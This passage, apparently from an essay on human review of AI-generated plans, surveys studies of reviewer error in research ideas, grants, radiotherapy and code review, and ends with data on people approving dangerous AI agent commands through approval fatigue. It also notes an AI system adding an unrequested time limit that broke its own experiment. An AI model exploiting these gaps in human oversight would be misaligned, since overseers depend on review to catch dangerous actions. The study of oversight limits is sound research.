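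Plan reviews contain both kinds. The hospital manager can compare two numbers to confirm that the new system holds as many records as the old one. Deciding whether the new system keeps the right information about each record requires the understanding of medical records that the hospital hoped to get from the AI.

Relying on AI may also erode this competence. Osano cites a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly a thousand secondary school students. Students with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor did better in practice than students who never had it, but worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers didn't have this effect. The experiment measured how well students solved problems, not how well they checked an AI's work, so it supports Osano's argument only indirectly. Osano leaves open whether people must learn to do a task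 themselves before they can check it, or whether that is just how schools have taught mathematics so far.

People may also not realise what they don't understand. Osano cites research in which students' confidence that they had understood technical material correlated only weakly with how well they had understood it. The knapsack volunteers, by contrast, gave lower estimates of their performance on the harder puzzles. The tasks were very different, but if both results carry over to plan review, reviewers will tend to send back plans that are hard to calculate and approve plans they have misunderstood.

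## What does a reviewer miss because it lies outside the model?

A plan can pass every check and still do harm through a link that the model leaves out. In the hospital plan, the model leaves out the fact that the pharmacy's label printers read the old database.

### The boat without oars

The computer scientist John McCarthy used a puzzle to show why such gaps are hard to close. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the missionaries will be eaten on any bank where the cannibals outnumber them. Three digits are enough to describe each situation. They give the number of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, so the puzzle starts at 331 and ends at 000. One solution takes 11 crossings. First a missionary and a cannibal cross (220), then the missionary rows back (321). Anyone can check the sequence in a minute or two.

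In *Missionaries and Cannibals*, McCarthy then imagines someone who suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, since the puzzle doesn't say there isn't one. On hearing the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or have no oars. If you add oars to the puzzle, he brings up a sea monster. These are silly ways to read a puzzle, but none of them contradicts its text, and a boat without oars would spoil the solution.

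No list of an action's preconditions is ever complete, which AI researchers call the qualification problem. The listed preconditions for "load the appointments" might be a table of patient numbers and enough disk space, but the step also needs electricity, a network cable that nobody unplugs and a password that doesn't expire on Saturday.

McCarthy's remedy, called circumscription, is a formal way of assuming that things are normal. You write the rule as "a boat can carry people across unless something prevents it", and then assume that nothing prevents it unless the known facts imply that something does. From the puzzle's facts alone, you conclude that the boat works. If you then learn that it leaks, you have to withdraw that conclusion. You never have to withdraw a conclusion for this reason in ordinary logic, because whatever follows from some facts still follows when you add more.

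In a puzzle, the assumption that nothing else matters is one of the rules. McCarthy points out that someone who met these six people at a real river should treat that assumption only as a hypothesis. He writes in *Circumscription* that a program with a plan based on such a hypothesis could carry out the plan at once or first look for more facts that might change it. A plan reviewer can likewise approve the plan at once or look for such facts first.

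McCarthy argues that using probabilities, such as a 1% chance that the boat fails for some unknown reason, doesn't solve this problem. People settle on the normal reading of a situation before they think of bridges or sea monsters, so these possibilities aren't among the outcomes that get a probability. A reviewer can still sensibly make a general allowance for surprises, as builders do when they set aside part of a budget, but that doesn't prompt anyone to make a specific check, such as ringing the pharmacy.

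### Effects that nobody lists

Lists of an action's effects are incomplete too, which is known as the ramification problem. In the hospital's model, the only effect of switching off the old database may be that the database is off. But the printers then have nothing to read, so the pharmacists have to write labels by hand, and by Monday lunchtime there is a queue.

Nobody could list every indirect effect of every action. Modellers can instead write general rules, such as "a device stops working when its data source is off", and let a program work out what follows. The program will find any effect that follows from the model, even if nobody listed it. For example, it will find the loss of labels if the hospital also has an inventory of where each device gets its data.

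The sociologist Robert Merton sorted the causes of such surprises in a 1936 paper on the unanticipated consequences of purposive action. The most obvious is ignorance, which for Merton included both missing facts and situations with too many interacting forces to predict. People also make errors, such as assuming that a method will work again because it worked last time. They may want the immediate result so much that they don't consider what else will follow, or feel that their values oblige them to act whatever the consequences.

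Merton's last cause is that a prediction can change what happens. Suppose the hospital announces that its records will be unavailable from midnight on Friday. Staff may then rush to enter the weekend's orders on Friday evening and overload the old system before the migration starts.

In Merton's account, only the part about too many interacting forces sounds like a shortage of computation. He also thought it was often reasonable to act on incomplete knowledge, because someone who tried to find out everything would have no time for anything else. He didn't count how often each cause operates.

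### Ratings before and after

One way to measure what reviewers miss is to compare their ratings of written plans with ratings of the results after the plans are carried out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, did this with 43 ideas for research on language models, 19 written by human experts and 24 by an AI system. Expert reviewers had already rated the written ideas. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers, within topics that the researcher had chosen. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their idea and wrote a short paper about it. Another 58 reviewers, who didn't know which ideas came from the AI, rated the results. All ratings are from 1 to 10.

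| | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Reviewers rated the AI's ideas higher than the human ideas on paper, but that lead disappeared once people tried them. The human ideas mostly kept their ratings, so reviewers were about right on how well those ideas would work on average, but they apparently had little idea which ones would work. Across the 19 human ideas, the correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For the AI's ideas it was 0.17.

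With so few ideas, chance alone can shift a correlation by 0.4 or more, so reviewers may have had moderate ability that the study couldn't detect. Reviewers also disagree with each other, which weakens any correlation.

The researchers and the second group of reviewers found several kinds of problem. One plan called for a dataset that doesn't exist, and another relied on two datasets that lacked the information about speakers it needed. Someone could have discovered both problems by looking up the datasets. The second group also complained much more often about missing comparisons with earlier methods. A careful reader could have noticed many of these gaps in the proposal, so inattention was partly to blame. But somebody had to run the experiment to learn whether a method beat a simple alternative, which one of the original reviewers had called "pretty hard to predict".

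### What grant scores predict

Research grants provide much larger samples. Panels of scientists at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) score proposals, and each proposal they discuss gets a percentile, where lower is better. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, followed more than 130,000 funded projects. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, they found that projects with scores one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-up patents.

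Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 projects that had scored in the best 20%, because the NIH's funding cutoff usually falls in that range. If you pick one project at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited project will have the better score only about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 projects with a percentile of zero, the best possible, 17% produced no citations.

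These two results conflict less than they seem to. In Fang and colleagues' data, projects with scores ten points better received about 96 more citations on average, which is a lot when the median is 128. But individual projects typically differed from the citation count predicted from their scores by around 600, so the scores explained less than 1% of the variation. Scores that barely help predict how any one project will do can still benefit an agency that funds thousands of them, but the hospital manager has only one plan to judge.

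In *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, Lindner and Nakamura (2015) argue that studies like these can't show whether the panels predict well. Both worked at the NIH centre that manages most of the reviews, so they weren't neutral, but their objections are strong. Only funded projects have results, and 97% of the projects in their data had scored in the best 30%. It is hard to see whether a score matters when nearly everyone in the sample has a good one. In their example, scores on a test for trainee pilots had a correlation of 0.64 with passing the course, but only 0.18 among the 13% of applicants with the best scores.

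NIH staff also negotiate changes with applicants after the review, such as redesigning or dropping a weak experiment, so the score may apply to a plan that nobody carried out. Citations are also a poor measure of success, because authors often cite whatever best supports their own case.

It's also debatable whether the scores are forecasts. NIH panels judge merit and potential impact, and a risky project can deserve a good score and still fail. But *Gender and disciplinary differences in grant proposal peer review* describes forecasting likely outcomes as part of a grant reviewer's job.

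Si and colleagues avoided the worst of these problems. They had ideas carried out whether or not reviewers liked them, allowed no substantial changes to the methods, and asked the first reviewers directly how effective each idea would be. The correlations were still close to zero, though in a far smaller sample. Lindner and Nakamura say that a proper test of NIH review would also need projects to be funded at random across the whole range of scores.

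### Predicting environmental damage

Environmental impact statements predict what a mine or dam will do to its surroundings, so auditors can return years later and check the predictions. Ralf Buckley did this for Australian projects in 1991. Among predictions precise enough to test, he put the average accuracy at 44%, where 100% would be exact. The predictions were less accurate where the damage was worse than expected.

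Even this probably understates what the statements missed, because an auditor checks the predictions in a statement and so leaves out any effect that nobody predicted. Better calculation could have improved some of the wrong predictions, but a more detailed simulation of groundwater is of limited use until someone drills a hole to find out what the rock is like.

### Would longer thought have helped?

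In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested experts on a narrow version of plan review. They took pairs of competing methods from published AI papers, removed the results, and asked which method had done better on a set of standard tests. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs, taking about nine minutes per judgement. Their majority verdict was right for 22 pairs, or 48.9%, when guessing would give 50%. Choosing the best expert on each topic after the fact raised this only to 60%. Reviewers with more time or computing power might have predicted better from the same information.

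The margin of error on 45 pairs is about 15 percentage points either way, and Wen and colleagues chose difficult pairs, so the experts may have been somewhat better than chance. The experts were often misled by ideas that involved complicated mathematics but didn't work.

Wen and colleagues also gave the task to the language models available at the time. They did no better than chance, including models that reason at length before answering. The researchers then trained one of them, GPT-4.1, on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, and its accuracy on 1,585 new pairs rose from 52% to 77%. When they instead trained it on its own written reasoning, keeping only reasoning that had led to correct answers, it scored 48%. The model improved by learning how other ideas had turned out, information that the two descriptions didn't contain. On the experts' 45 pairs, the system trained on outcomes was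 right 64% of the time.

Experts in the natural sciences find prediction hard too, but they seem to know when they can't do it. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) drew 405 questions from recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, and gave experts the set-up of an experiment in their own specialty. The experts predicted the result correctly about 20% of the time. They also rated how feasible it was to predict the result without doing the experiment. Their predictions were right about 80% of the time when they considered this very feasible, and about 5% of the time when they considered it impossible. More thought probably wouldn't have helped much with the questions they considered impossible.

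However, Sehwag and colleagues told the experts which measurement to predict, while nobody has asked the hospital manager about the label printers.

A newer study, *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), found that longer thought did help. Bansal and colleagues gave language models a working program, its score on a task, and a proposed change with its code, and asked them to predict the new score. They had AI systems propose the changes and asked for half of them to make the score worse, so the models couldn't just assume an improvement.

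The best predictor was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Its predictions accounted for 35% of the variation in the 269 results at its lowest reasoning setting and 49% at its highest. Under a simple statistical model that Bansal and colleagues use, picking the idea Opus ranked first would yield about 59% of the best idea's benefit at the low setting and 70% at the high one. The two weakest AI models gained almost nothing from more reasoning.

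Thinking longer probably helped here because the models were given most of what determined the result. One task was to predict which online requests for a free pizza would succeed, and one proposal was to give the program data on whether the giver's username was known. This probably gives the answer away, because a request is unlikely to have a known giver unless someone gave a pizza, and the models had all the information they needed to infer this. Opus 5.5 correctly predicted a very large improvement, while the weakest model, Kimi K3, predicted a decline.

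Half of the variation remained unexplained even at the highest setting. In a task about dog breeds, Opus 5.5 predicted that a change would do serious harm, but the change helped by nearly as much as it was predicted to hurt. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so some of the unexplained variation is noise that nobody could have predicted. A few ideas failed for reasons outside their descriptions. For example, an AI system sometimes gave its program a time limit that nobody had asked for, and the program stopped before training finished.

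In machine learning, an experiment is a computation. Each run in this study had to finish within 15 minutes, so a reviewer with a spare computer could try the idea. More computing power can therefore replace a pilot study here, but it can't for a drug trial or a dam.

### When a simulation finds the missing effect

Computation can also expose effects that reviewers would miss in plans that aren't programs. A good example is a paradox that the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city every morning, through either Ashby or Barton. The road from the suburb to Ashby takes 1 minute for every 100 cars on it, and the road from Ashby to the city always takes 45 minutes. The road from the suburb to Barton always takes 45 minutes, and the road from Barton to the city takes 1 minute for every 100 cars. The drivers split evenly, so each journey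 takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

The council now plans a link from Ashby to Barton that takes practically no time to drive. It would make everyone's journey longer, although a reviewer would probably expect it to help or, at worst, make no difference. The road to Ashby takes at most 40 minutes even if everyone uses it, while the road to Barton takes 45, so every driver goes to Ashby. From there, the link and the second congested road also take at most 40 minutes, while the other road takes 45, so every driver takes the link. The journey now takes 80 minutes, and no driver can save time by switching back, because either of the old routes would take 85.

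A simulation shows that the new road slows everyone down, even if nobody listed that effect beforehand. It calculates the slowdown from the travel times and the rule that drivers take the quickest route. A simpler simulation, in which traffic stays on its old roads, would not show this. So a richer model, and the computing power to run it, can reveal a consequence that the reviewer overlooked.

In 1975, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences similarly left smoke from fires out of its review of the long-term effects of a large nuclear war. It considered the dust that explosions would throw up, and expected only modest changes in climate. In 1982, Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that burning cities and forests would produce a great deal of smoke. A year later, Richard Turco and colleagues included the smoke in a computer model of the atmosphere, which predicted that temperatures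 over land would fall far below freezing. Later, more detailed models predicted less extreme cooling, but still enough to threaten harvests.

The simulation revealed a danger that the committee's experts had missed, and nobody could have estimated its size by reading about fires. But it was Crutzen and Birks who thought of considering the smoke.

The hospital could find its label printers with very little computation. If technicians spent a week logging every device that connected to the old database, the printers would appear in the log, and someone could ask what they were for. Rehearsing the migration on a copy of the database might not reveal them, because the printers would keep reading the original and the pharmacy would still get its labels.

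## Do reviewers miss errors because they do not look?

The early deletion of the hospital's backup was visible in the plan itself, but only to someone who compared step 31 with the test of the new system in step 38, and a 40-step plan has 780 pairs of steps. This is how long a complete check would take at 30 seconds per check:

| What the manager checks | Number of checks | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Each step alone | 40 | 20 minutes |
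| Every pair of steps | 780 | 6.5 hours |
| Every group of three steps | 9,880 | 82 hours |

All three tasks are in P, so they count as easy in complexity theory. A computer making a million checks a second would finish the last row in a hundredth of a second, while the manager would need two working weeks.

In practice, people choose what to compare. If only two of the 40 steps delete anything, comparing each of them with all the others takes less than 40 minutes. Someone who has lost data by deleting a backup too early would go straight to the step that confirms the new system works and finish in a minute. So how long a review takes depends heavily on which steps the reviewer compares, and a reviewer with 20 minutes will leave most combinations unexamined.

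### Wrong margins in radiotherapy

Radiotherapy is a good field in which to study this because experts check every plan before treatment and software increasingly writes the plans. A doctor prescribes a dose of radiation, measured in gray. Someone outlines the tumour or organ on a CT scan and adds a margin of a few millimetres in case it moves. The planner then arranges the beams so that the enlarged outline, called the planning target volume, receives the dose. A medical physicist reviews the plan. *Early detection of potential errors during patient treatment planning* cites a 2009 estimate that getting one patient from consultation to treatment takes about 270 steps, about 100 of them in planning.

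Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, tested this review on plans written entirely by software. They made plans for 20 prostate cancer patients and deliberately entered wrong information for five of them. Some plans had a dose of 66 gray instead of 60. Four had a 3 mm margin in every direction, although the written rules called for 4 mm behind the prostate, 6 mm on its other sides and 5 mm around the lymph nodes. Five physicists reviewed all 20 plans without knowing which errors to expect.

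The physicists caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions and never flagged a correct one. They did much worse on margins. Specificity in this table is the share of correct margins that a physicist left unflagged:

| Physicist | Wrong margins caught, out of 4 | Correct margins flagged as wrong, out of 16 | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 14 | 13% |
| B | 4 | 11 | 31% |
| C | 4 | 6 | 63% |
| D and E | 0 | 0 | 100% |

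D and E missed every wrong margin because they didn't look. Neither commented on the margins of any plan. A, B and C looked but couldn't measure margins reliably. A flagged 18 of the 20 plans, and only 22% of those flags were right, compared with 20% if A had flagged every plan. Two of these physicists measured by hand on the screen, which is difficult because a margin is three-dimensional and some of the outlines are small. The third rebuilt the margins in a different program, but programs build the same margin slightly differently, so correct plans looked wrong. Reviewers probably missed the prescription errors because they didn't look, since comparing 66 with 60 takes no skill.

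None of this is computationally hard. Court and colleagues think two programs should agree on a margin to within a millimetre. The wrong margins were 3 mm too narrow around most of the prostate, so an automatic check could probably have found them.

For the second ten patients, the researchers added "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" to the name of each target outline, which put the answer on the screen. D and E still missed both wrong margins in this group. B and C flagged fewer correct plans than before, but Court and colleagues concluded that the labels hadn't helped, because the physicists seemed to pay little attention to the names. Nobody had told them to expect margin information there.

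The physicists then reviewed the first ten plans again, with an extra outline drawn 5 mm outside the organ for comparison. Specificity didn't improve. But one of the two physicists who had never mentioned margins began to flag them, because the issue had come to that physicist's attention between the two reviews.

A physicist who looked only at the dose figures would have had no reason to worry, because the software had measured them on its own target, which was smaller than the one the rules called for. In the plans with narrow margins, 98% of the software's prostate target received at least 59.0 gray (the median across plans), above the required 57. On the target that the rules called for, the figure was 56.2.

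The study covered five physicists from one cancer centre and four wrong margins, so it can't show how often physicists in general skip this check. The physicists' experience ranged from three months to ten years and didn't seem to affect who caught the errors.

### How much physicists catch

In *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016) examined three years of serious near misses at one institution. Of these, 356 began before the physics review, which could have caught 180 of them. Of those 180, 125 went through the review, and the physicists caught 47 of the 125 (38%).

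So the physicists missed 78 errors that they could have caught, and the review couldn't have caught another 176. Even perfectly attentive physicists would have missed about half of the errors. The record also leaves out errors that nobody found and any that physicists fixed without reporting, so the true detection rate could be lower or higher than 38%.

Planting errors avoids this problem because the researchers know what there is to find. Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*, put 17 errors into six mock patient charts and gave the charts to eight physicists, who caught 67% of the errors. They caught 92% of mismatches between the planned and prescribed doses, but none noticed that one plan used the wrong CT scan. This error is serious because the beams would be aimed using the wrong images. Comparing the scan date with the patient's appointment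 date could reveal it.

A third figure, often cited beside these two, measures how many errors a check could have caught. In *Quality control quantification (QCQ)*, Ford, Terezakis and colleagues read reports of 292 potentially serious incidents at two clinics and judged which of 15 common checks could have caught each one. The physics review could have caught 63%, more than any other single check, and seven checks together could have caught 97%. Later papers sometimes cite these figures as the shares of errors that the checks actually caught.

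Multiple checks help even when each is unreliable. In Ford and colleagues' data, about four checks could have caught a typical serious incident. If each caught 38% of the errors it could have caught, and they missed errors independently, together they would catch about 85%, because 0.62⁴ is about 0.15. But reviewers often don't miss errors independently. If four reviewers don't think to check the margins, a fifth who doesn't think of it either won't catch the errors there.

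One of the later layers is chart rounds, weekly meetings where doctors look through each other's plans. In *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020) secretly inserted plans with errors into these meetings at their own hospital, and their colleagues caught 55% of them. *Restructuring Our Approach to Peer Review* (Chera, Potters and Marks, 2020), an editorial on the study, puts the average time per patient at 75 seconds. That is short even for chart rounds. *Quality assurance peer review chart rounds in 2011* (2012), a survey of American teaching hospitals, found a median of 2.7 minutes.

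The doctors caught 75% of the planted errors in the first half hour of a meeting and 25% in the last. The plans presented late in a meeting presumably weren't much harder to judge, so the likely reasons are tiredness, hurry and people leaving early. The percentages are imprecise because so few plans were planted, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap this large.

### Telling reviewers where to look

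If reviewers miss errors mostly because they look in the wrong places, telling them where to look should help even if they get no extra time. In *Development and validation of a checklist* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022), eight physicists each reviewed ten plans written by software, five of which contained errors. They caught 68% of the errors. Two weeks later, they reviewed ten new plans with a 90-item checklist and caught 88%.

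The physicists had also had practice by then, so the checklist may not explain all of the improvement. The researchers then cut the list to 18 items because most of the physicists had complained about its length. They tested the shorter list on a group of physicists in training, giving it to some of them at random. The trainees with the list caught 70% of the errors and those without it caught 53%, a difference that could be due to chance.

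The reviewers said the checklist didn't make their reviews longer. If that's right, they found more errors by using the same time differently. Even 30 seconds on each of the 100 or so planning steps would take 50 minutes, but most of them took less than half an hour per plan. The checklist helped most with an error in how the software had scaled the dose, which 25% of the physicists caught without the checklist and 75% caught with it. It helped the trainees much less when the plan didn't cover the region the doctor wanted to treat. None of them caught this error without the checklist and only one in six did with it, probably because recognising the region takes experience.

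*Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (2023), a follow-up study of the same planning software, found that people can also notice an error and let it through. Nealon, Douglas and colleagues asked radiation therapists to approve CT scans while saying any concerns aloud. One therapist named every error and clearly understood the risks, then approved all the scans because of distractions in the room. Physicists in the same study reviewed an outline of a tumour region with ten slices missing. None of them noticed, although the software had warned of large edits, and they still rated their confidence in using the software at 4 out of 5. They said they weren't used to being responsible for outlines and that the report they had to read was overwhelmingly long.

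Layout mattered too. Four doctors in training caught 75% of the errors in a prescription form that packed its information into dense lists. Five other trainees caught all of them in a redesigned version that spread the same information out. The samples are tiny, but if the improvement is real, it came from making the errors easier to see.

Many of these checks don't need a human. *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool* (Semeniuk and Wroe, 2026) notes that programs can verify large numbers of plan settings in seconds. In *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document*, Xia, LaHurd and colleagues (2020) describe a program that checks 27 things, such as whether all the beams aim at the same point. After their clinic introduced it alongside checklists and standard documents, errors fell from 3.4% to 1.5% of plans, and serious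 errors and near misses fell from 0.6% to 0.1%. Other things changed at the clinic over those six years, so the program may not explain the whole improvement.

A program like this could free the physicist to think about the rest of the plan. *Improving treatment plan evaluation with automation* warns that tedious manual checks can draw physicists' attention to mundane details and make them more likely to miss serious errors. But a program can check only what someone has written it to check, and the clinic added new items as staff discovered new kinds of error.

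### Asking for security flaws

A cleaner test comes from software, where developers usually review each other's changes before adding them to a program. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them professional developers, to review the same code, which contained two security flaws. The code wrote users' private data into an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly. The researchers gave one randomly chosen group no special instructions. They gave another group a definition of a security flaw and asked them to look for such flaws.

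| Instructions | Noticed the private data in the log | Noticed the weak password protection |
|---|---|---|
| None (33 people) | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security flaws (41 people) | 46% | 61% |

The request gave reviewers no new information about the code and didn't simplify it, but it raised detection of the first flaw from one person in 33 to nearly half the group. Two other groups also got a security checklist, in one case a short list tailored to this code. They did no better than the group that was only asked to look. The radiotherapy checklists may have worked because they were also the reviewers' first prompt to check particular things.

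Afterwards, the researchers revealed the flaws and asked reviewers why they had missed them. For the private data, reviewers without instructions mostly said they had been thinking about something else, such as the structure of the code, or had overlooked the line. For the password protection, the most common reason was not knowing enough, even among those asked to look for security flaws. One reviewer with a checklist saw that the code used MD5 and judged it a good choice.

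Reviewers missed the weak password protection for at least two reasons. Asking them to look cut misses from 79% to 39%, so about half were failures to look. Most of those who still missed it seem to have lacked the concept, and telling them to look harder wouldn't have helped. People's accounts of their own mistakes aren't fully reliable, but the experiment supports this one, because experience with security was clearly related to catching the flaw among people asked to look.

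A few people said that finding such flaws wasn't their job, and one assumed that there would be a separate security assessment. Reviewers can also look less closely because they trust the draft. For example, in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues found that the accuracy of outlines that doctors had supervised still depended strongly on the AI's first version.

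All of these failures are computational in a loose sense, because attention limits how much a person can process, and the table at the start of this section treats them that way. But reviewers in the code experiment improved greatly without becoming better at computing anything, and physicists D and E missed an error that a label on the screen described. Their choice of what to examine limited them. Complexity classes don't measure this limit, because a checker in complexity theory always performs every step of its method.

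### When errors are rare

Reviewers encounter errors far more often in experiments than at work. Court and colleagues put errors in a quarter of their plans, and half the plans in the checklist trial contained errors. In Xia and colleagues' clinic, serious errors and near misses occurred in about one plan in 170, even before the automatic checks. AAPM (2024), the American association of medical physicists, recommends practising on simulated errors because a physicist may check several plans before encountering a significant problem.

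People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. The pictures were no harder to search when tools were rare. People apparently gave up sooner, or had come to expect that there was no tool.

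Not looking is partly reasonable. Suppose something looks slightly odd in 80% of bad plans and 10% of good ones. If half of all plans are bad, an odd-looking plan is bad 89% of the time, and a reviewer should investigate. If only six plans in a thousand are bad, about 104 of the thousand will look odd, and about five of those will be bad. A reviewer who investigates every odd-looking plan will then find that about 95% of them are good, and may well stop investigating.

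Detection rates in ordinary work are therefore probably lower than in most of these experiments. The chart rounds were a more realistic test because the doctors weren't supposed to know that errors had been planted, but more and more of them learned of the study as it went on. According to Chera and colleagues, the doctors caught 33% of the planted errors in the first five weeks and 73% in the last four. Other things may also have changed, but we would expect this rise if people look harder once they believe there is something to find. Talcott and colleagues suggest planting errors in chart rounds routinely.

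### Twice as much to review

AI systems can write plans and code much faster than people can read them, so reviewers may soon have less time for each item. The simplest way to express the problem is an inequality from Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*:

V × L ≤ C

Here V is the number of items to review in a given period, L is the time a proper review of one item takes, and C is the total time reviewers have. Ten reviewers with ten hours a week each can spend 30 minutes on each of 200 items. If the number of items doubles, they must either skip half or spend 15 minutes on each.

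Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis but cites evidence from patent offices that fits it. When a promotion leaves examiners with fewer hours per application, they search less and approve more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. If submissions grow by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the problem by only 2.6 years.

One software company has already been through such an increase. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a company whose technology chief wanted them to double their output with AI. By April 2026, ten months later, output per developer had nearly doubled, and AI had written about 90% of the changes. Each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. Here is how review changed over the study:

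| Share of changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The share of changes that developers later had to undo fell slightly, though it should have risen if overload simply let more bad changes through. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

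This is evidence against the view that less human attention must mean worse results. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people no longer looked for, or human comments had rarely been about the kind of flaw that makes developers undo a change. The damage could also be slow to appear. Nobody will undo a change that writes private data into a log until somebody notices the problem, and the code experiment suggests that almost nobody notices such problems unless they are looking for them. He and colleagues regard their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say that they can't rule out harm that takes longer to appear. The company also had unlimited access to AI tools, which made it an unusually favourable place to try reducing human attention.

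Reviewers did engage with some of the AI's work. AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than comparable changes and took about 20% longer to be accepted after the first human review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a study of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. But the paper also cites research showing that many AI-written changes get no review at all.

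The trend is similar in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that by June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for other changes. About 80% of the changes made without AI still got a formal human review, as in 2024, but reviewers said much less about them. Fewer comments don't prove that reviewers read less carefully, since cleaner code would also need fewer.

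*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found no support for the idea that those who use AI to review code avoid having too much to review. Interviews suggest one reason is that people turn to AI reviewers because they are already overloaded.

### Approving one command at a time

People who work with AI agents often review actions one at a time instead of as a plan. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of these requests and announced that an automatic classifier would make most of these decisions by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result of so many requests as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying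 close attention to what they approve.

The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers aren't looking, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe. Testing this requires commands known to be dangerous. The website Hyrax reports that in one such test by Anthropic, people blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic sells the product and had a reason to want fewer interruptions, but the gap is very large.

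People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same, so it's hard to attribute the decline to harder commands, unless later ones depended more on what had happened before. But fatigue within a session can't be the main problem, because people let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start. They may have developed a habit of approving commands in earlier sessions, or they may not have recognised the danger.

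Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through permission requests by reflex. That's plausible, but people can also reject a plan without finding a flaw in it, because they have changed their minds about what they want.

Asking for approval one step at a time has another disadvantage when a flaw involves two steps. If the hospital's AI asked the manager to approve each of the 40 steps as it came up, the request to delete the backup would come after 30 others, most of them harmless, and the manager would have to decide without seeing step 38.

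## How far does the planner's account decide the verdict?

Even a manager who reads all 40 steps carefully may judge the plan only against the risks and alternatives that the planner mentions. Suppose the AI's summary lists four risks: the import may run late, a disk may fill up, the network may drop, and staff may forget their new passwords. The manager considers how likely each one is, sees that the plan deals with it, and feels that the risks are under control. The AI also mentions spreading the work over three weekends, and the manager agrees that one weekend is better. The manager doesn't think to worry about the pharmacy, or to consult the departments first and migrate next month, because the summary mentions neither.

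### The car that won't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how well people notice gaps in a list of dangers. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. Theirs covered why a car might not start, with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". College students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and estimated how many delays each branch caused. Some students saw the full tree, and others saw one with three branches missing. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover all possibilities.

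The same psychologists give the average answers in a later chapter, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*:

| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | Three branches missing (29 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% |
| Starting system | 20% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5% | not shown |
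| All other problems | 8% | 14% |

Students with the full tree attributed 47% of the delays to the last four rows. The second group should therefore have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put 14% there and blamed the battery and the fuel system instead. A third group, whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, gave "all other problems" 23% when it should have had 61%. In a follow-up study, people who saw an incomplete tree also thought that cars were less likely to fail to start.

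Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience made the same mistake. With the first incomplete tree, they gave "all other problems" 22%, while other mechanics' answers to the full tree implied 44%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. The mechanics did a little better than that suggests, since they moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems" and the students moved only 16%, but the groups of mechanics were small.

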